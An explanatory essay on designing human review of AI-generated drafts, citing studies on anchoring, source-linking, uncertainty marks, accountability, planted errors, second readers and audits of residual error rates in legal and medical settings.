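People who see a suggestion first tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. If reviewers have to write down their own answer before they see the suggestion, a wrong suggestion appears as a disagreement they must resolve.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. A supposed AI system gave correct advice on the first two cases and wrong advice on the third. Half of the participants gave their verdict before seeing the advice, and half gave it afterwards. In this experiment and a second one, wrong advice made people less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging. Agudo and colleagues also describe a study of meal choices in which people who answered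 first followed wrong advice less often but still followed some of it.

Doctors did not benefit in the same way. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 American doctors work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the model's opinion first averaged 85%, those who answered first and then revised averaged 82%, and the average without AI was 75%. The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance, but doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

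The two results are compatible. Nobody planted errors in the doctors' trial, and the model alone scored close to 90%, so starting from its answer was usually a good idea. Answering first protects people from the model's errors, but it may also make them benefit less from its correct answers.

It also takes time. The doctors who answered first spent about a minute longer on each case. The difference rose to about a minute and a half when Everett and colleagues excluded those who had not followed the instructions. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often find the most effective designs of this kind frustrating. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three such designs failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases.

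For a long document, answering first would mean writing the document, which defeats the purpose of using a model. With less effort, reviewers could list the points that a good draft must contain before reading the model's. This might help them notice omissions, since the draft itself doesn't show what is missing.

### Linking claims to sources and marking doubtful ones

Another approach is to make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Linking each claim to its supporting passage reduces the effort of checking.

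In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked models' answers to arithmetic and reading questions. They worked faster when highlights connected the facts in an answer to the facts in the question. Faster checking helps reviewers who don't have time to check every claim. If highlights cut the time per claim from four minutes to one, a reviewer with 40 minutes could check all 40 claims in the earlier memo instead of ten.

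Faster checking is not necessarily more accurate, though. Earlier research cited in *HoT* found that poor highlights made people less accurate. A link can also lead to the right words in the wrong context, as with the court opinion that only described a defendant's announcement about Second Life. The reviewer has to read the text around the linked passage to catch that kind of error. The draft also has no links to facts it left out.

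Software can also mark the passages most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gives the best evidence that this helps. In this trial, 72 doctors trained to use AI diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14 points by which flawed advice lowered doctors' scores in the earlier trial in Pakistan, although the two trials used different models. Because the same doctors saw both the test accuracy and the traffic lights, the trial can't show which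 of them worked.

The danger is that the software leaves some errors unmarked. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of individual passages, warns that readers may assume somebody has checked the unmarked text, even though it can contain errors that the model repeats every time. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a detector based on a language model at least partly marked 75% of 10,066 hallucinated passages. GPT-5.4 classified 64% of the misses as mistakes by the human labellers. If those classifications were right, the detector still missed about one in nine real hallucinations.

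Marks can even cause a reviewer to catch fewer errors. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors without marks, but with them catches 90% of the marked errors and only 20% of the unmarked ones. The overall detection rate depends on how well the software separates true claims from false ones. The table assumes that the software marks a fifth of the true claims and that the confidence scores follow bell curves of equal width. Its two AUROC values are close to the ends of the range that Yona and colleagues found in published work.

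| AUROC of the software | False claims marked | False claims the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | None | 60% |
| 0.71 | 48% | 54% |
| 0.85 | 73% | 71% |

With the weaker software, the reviewer would do better without any marks. An organisation that introduces marks should therefore measure how many unmarked errors its reviewers catch, as well as how many marked ones.

### Warnings, training and accountability

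Warnings about AI errors are easy to add to a review process. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to classify images of fictitious tissue samples with help from a biased AI system. Students who were told that the system was wrong 20% of the time were less likely to follow its mistakes than students who were told it was right 80% of the time. In a later experiment, however, people who received both a warning and the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked without AI, so the warning didn't fully cancel the effect of bad advice. The AI had little to offer in this task, because people could easily see for themselves whether dark or light cells were more common.

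Training doesn't fully protect reviewers either, as the first trial in Pakistan and Deloitte's Australian report showed.

Reviewers may also skip checks because nobody will ask whether they did them. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* cites a March 2026 paper as saying that service workers fail to check AI output mainly because no one is paying attention to the errors. The paper, Le and Kunz's *When humans stop thinking*, makes the slightly different argument that people neglect checking when they don't expect to have to justify it to anyone.

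Le and Kunz ran six experiments with 1,370 participants, including 160 retail workers. In the first experiment, participants played employees of a marketing agency and approved or rejected four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two of the posts contained errors, such as a claim that the shop was open 24 hours a day. Some participants were told to check everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Others were told that basic checks were enough and that no manager would look.

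Participants who felt less accountable reported more complacency, meaning they had neglected to check. Each extra point on the complacency scale was associated with 60% to 75% higher odds of accepting a false post. But feeling less accountable had no significant direct effect on accepting one. The main analysis used how accountable people said they felt rather than the group they were assigned to, so it loses much of the benefit of random assignment. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more carefully. The experiments make it plausible that accountability improves checking, but they don't show how many more errors it would catch.

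Another of their experiments, about a warranty claim, compared two ways of holding reviewers accountable. When participants expected to be judged on whether they had followed procedure, the more complacent ones were more inclined to accept the AI's mistake. Complacency made no significant difference when they expected to be judged on results. A firm that asks reviewers to sign a checklist may therefore get signatures without much real checking. Judging reviewers on results is difficult, though, because the firm can't tell an unnoticed error from a correct statement.

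### Planting known errors

An organisation can get around that difficulty by planting errors in some drafts and recording which ones its reviewers catch. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, since people in the luggage experiment missed a much smaller share of the tools when tools were common.

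Suppose a hospital plants 200 errors in drafts over several months and its doctors catch 150 of them. Their detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 69% to 81%. If they also caught 30 real errors in the same drafts, there were probably about 40 real errors, so about ten got through.

This estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the model's own. If they are easier, the hospital will overestimate how many of the model's errors its doctors catch. Reusing errors that reviewers caught in the past makes this problem worse, because those are the ones people can catch. The measured rate also applies only while the planting continues, since reviewers may relax when it stops.

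The main risk is that a planted error reaches a patient or a court. In the example, doctors missed 50 of them, so software must track every planted error and remove any that remain before anyone uses the document. Reviewers also spend time correcting the planted errors. Researchers have mostly planted errors to measure detection, as in the patient-message experiment. The idea that planted errors keep professionals alert while they review text is therefore still an inference from other tasks.

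### A second reader, human or model

If two readers each catch 70% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they should catch 91%, because both miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). But some errors are hard for everyone, which lowers the combined rate. Suppose each reader catches 95% of the easier half of the errors and 45% of the harder half. Each still catches 70% overall, but together they catch only about 85%.

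The second reader must also check the text carefully. In an experiment on scheduling appointments, Le and Kunz found that complacent participants were less willing to check the AI's work when told that their job depended on a team. Among those told that they worked alone, complacency made no significant difference. This fits the Kansas brief, where extra signatures added almost no checking. Readers who don't see each other's corrections, and who know that someone will compare their results, have less opportunity to rely on each other.

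Comparing two readers' results also gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose the first reader finds 20 errors, the second finds 18, and 12 of them are the same. The second reader found 12 of the first reader's 20, or 60%, so the 18 are probably about 60% of all the errors, which makes about 30 in total. The readers found 26 between them, so about four remain. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for both readers to find. The method needs no planted errors, but it doubles the work of review.

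A second model is much cheaper than a second person. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of data from published sources and asked a model to check it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four passages of random text, and it cited page numbers as the source of two of the random passages. It caught none of the 40 cells whose contents belonged in a different row or column. Newer models do better, as the GPT-5 citation checker showed, but that checker also raised many false alarms, which a lawyer would have to spend time dismissing.

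Two models may also make the same mistake because they learned from much of the same text or relied on the same faulty document. Suppose the critic would make half of the writer's errors itself, and catches none of those but 80% of the rest. It then catches 40% of all the errors. Adding more critics that would make the same mistakes cannot raise the total above 50%.

A critic can also adopt a mistake from the answer it is checking. Everett and colleagues instructed their model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer. But in a sample of cases, the model's own list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the model had seen them and 3% when it had not. To get a more independent opinion, an organisation could give the second model the sources and the question without the first answer, and then compare the two answers.

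### How an organisation can measure its own error rate

To find out how many errors get through review, an organisation has to audit a random sample of the outputs its reviewers have approved. The auditors should have the original sources and enough time. Suppose they find errors in 12 of 2,000 approved notes, and an earlier test with planted errors showed that they catch 80% of faulty notes. The true number of faulty notes in the sample is about 15, which is a residual error rate of 0.75%.

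If the auditors find no errors at all, the rule of three applies. To show that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 clean checks. If they notice only a fraction *d* of faulty outputs, the upper limit after *n* clean checks rises from 3/*n* to about

3/(*nd*).

With *d* at 70%, the 30,000 checks become about 43,000.

The calculation assumes that the sample is random. If staff choose which documents to send to the auditors, they may leave out the rushed or difficult ones. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which is untrue when one faulty template produces the same mistake in hundreds of letters.

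The hardest condition to meet is keeping the system the same throughout the audit. An organisation that audits 50 outputs a day would need 600 working days, or more than two years, to reach 30,000. By then it would probably have replaced the model, rewritten its instructions and hired new reviewers, and checks of the old system would be weak evidence about the new one. At 20 minutes per check, the audit would also take 10,000 hours. Most organisations can therefore show that their residual error rate is below 1 in 100 or perhaps 1 in 1,000, but not 1 in 10,000.

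### What checking costs

A model saves time only if prompting it, checking its work and correcting its mistakes take less time than doing the job without it. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that people who used AI for parts of a task were 24.3% faster than those who worked without it, while people who handed over whole tasks were 17.7% slower, because they spent their time reviewing and debugging. The second figure is uncertain because only about a quarter of the recorded workflows involved AI, and only a quarter of the AI users handed over whole tasks. Those users also chose to hand over the tasks rather than being assigned to do so, and AI tools have improved since 2025.

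Whether checking is cheaper than doing the work depends on the task. The comparisons in the last column are rough judgements.

| Task | What a full check requires | Cost compared with doing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Copying figures from a filing | Opening the linked line for each figure | Much lower |
| Supporting a legal argument with cases | Reading the relevant part of each case | Lower |
| Summarising a patient's record | Reading the whole record to look for omissions | About the same |
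| Finding every case on a point of law | Repeating the search | About the same |
| Grading an exam | Grading it again | About the same |

The last row comes from workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025). Most participants overseeing an AI system that graded students' tests started by grading all the tests by hand and comparing the results. This is thorough but saves no time. Some later proposed checking only the cases where they expected the AI to do worse, such as tests with zero or full marks.

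Organisations can make that choice more systematically. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses experts' verdicts on a sample of answers to decide which answers can be released without expert review. It aims to automate as much as possible while keeping the error rate among the released answers below a target. This cuts the cost of review, but like conformal abstention, it depends on new questions resembling the sample.

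### How much detection high-stakes work needs

If 1% of a model's claims are false and an organisation can tolerate only one false claim in 10,000, its reviewers must catch 99% of the errors. None of the trials of review design comes close to showing that reviewers can do this. Most measured how well people did overall, and few involved professionals checking a finished document with its sources at hand.

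A randomized trial could settle whether better-designed review catches more errors. It would assign lawyers or doctors to ordinary review or to a redesigned version, which might include linked sources, a list of required points written in advance, and a second reader who works independently. Researchers would plant invented facts, misreadings of sources, omissions and errors of judgement in about 1% of the claims, and run the trial for months to see whether attention fades. They would record how long reviewers took and which true claims they made false. A third group would do the same work without AI, since people also make mistakes.

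By the rule of three, reviewers would have to catch all of 300 planted errors to show a detection rate of at least 99%. If 1% of claims contained errors, they would have to review 30,000 claims, or 750 documents of 40 claims each. At four minutes per claim, a single reader would need 2,000 hours, which is expensive but possible for a large hospital group or law firm.

If the redesigned review passed this test and took clearly less time than working without AI, its defenders would be right that earlier failures came from poor design. If reviewers could pass only by spending as long as the original work would have taken, the design would be safe but using the model would save no time. If detection levelled off at 85% or 90% however long reviewers spent, an organisation that needed no more than one error in 10,000 would have to find a model that made far fewer errors before review.
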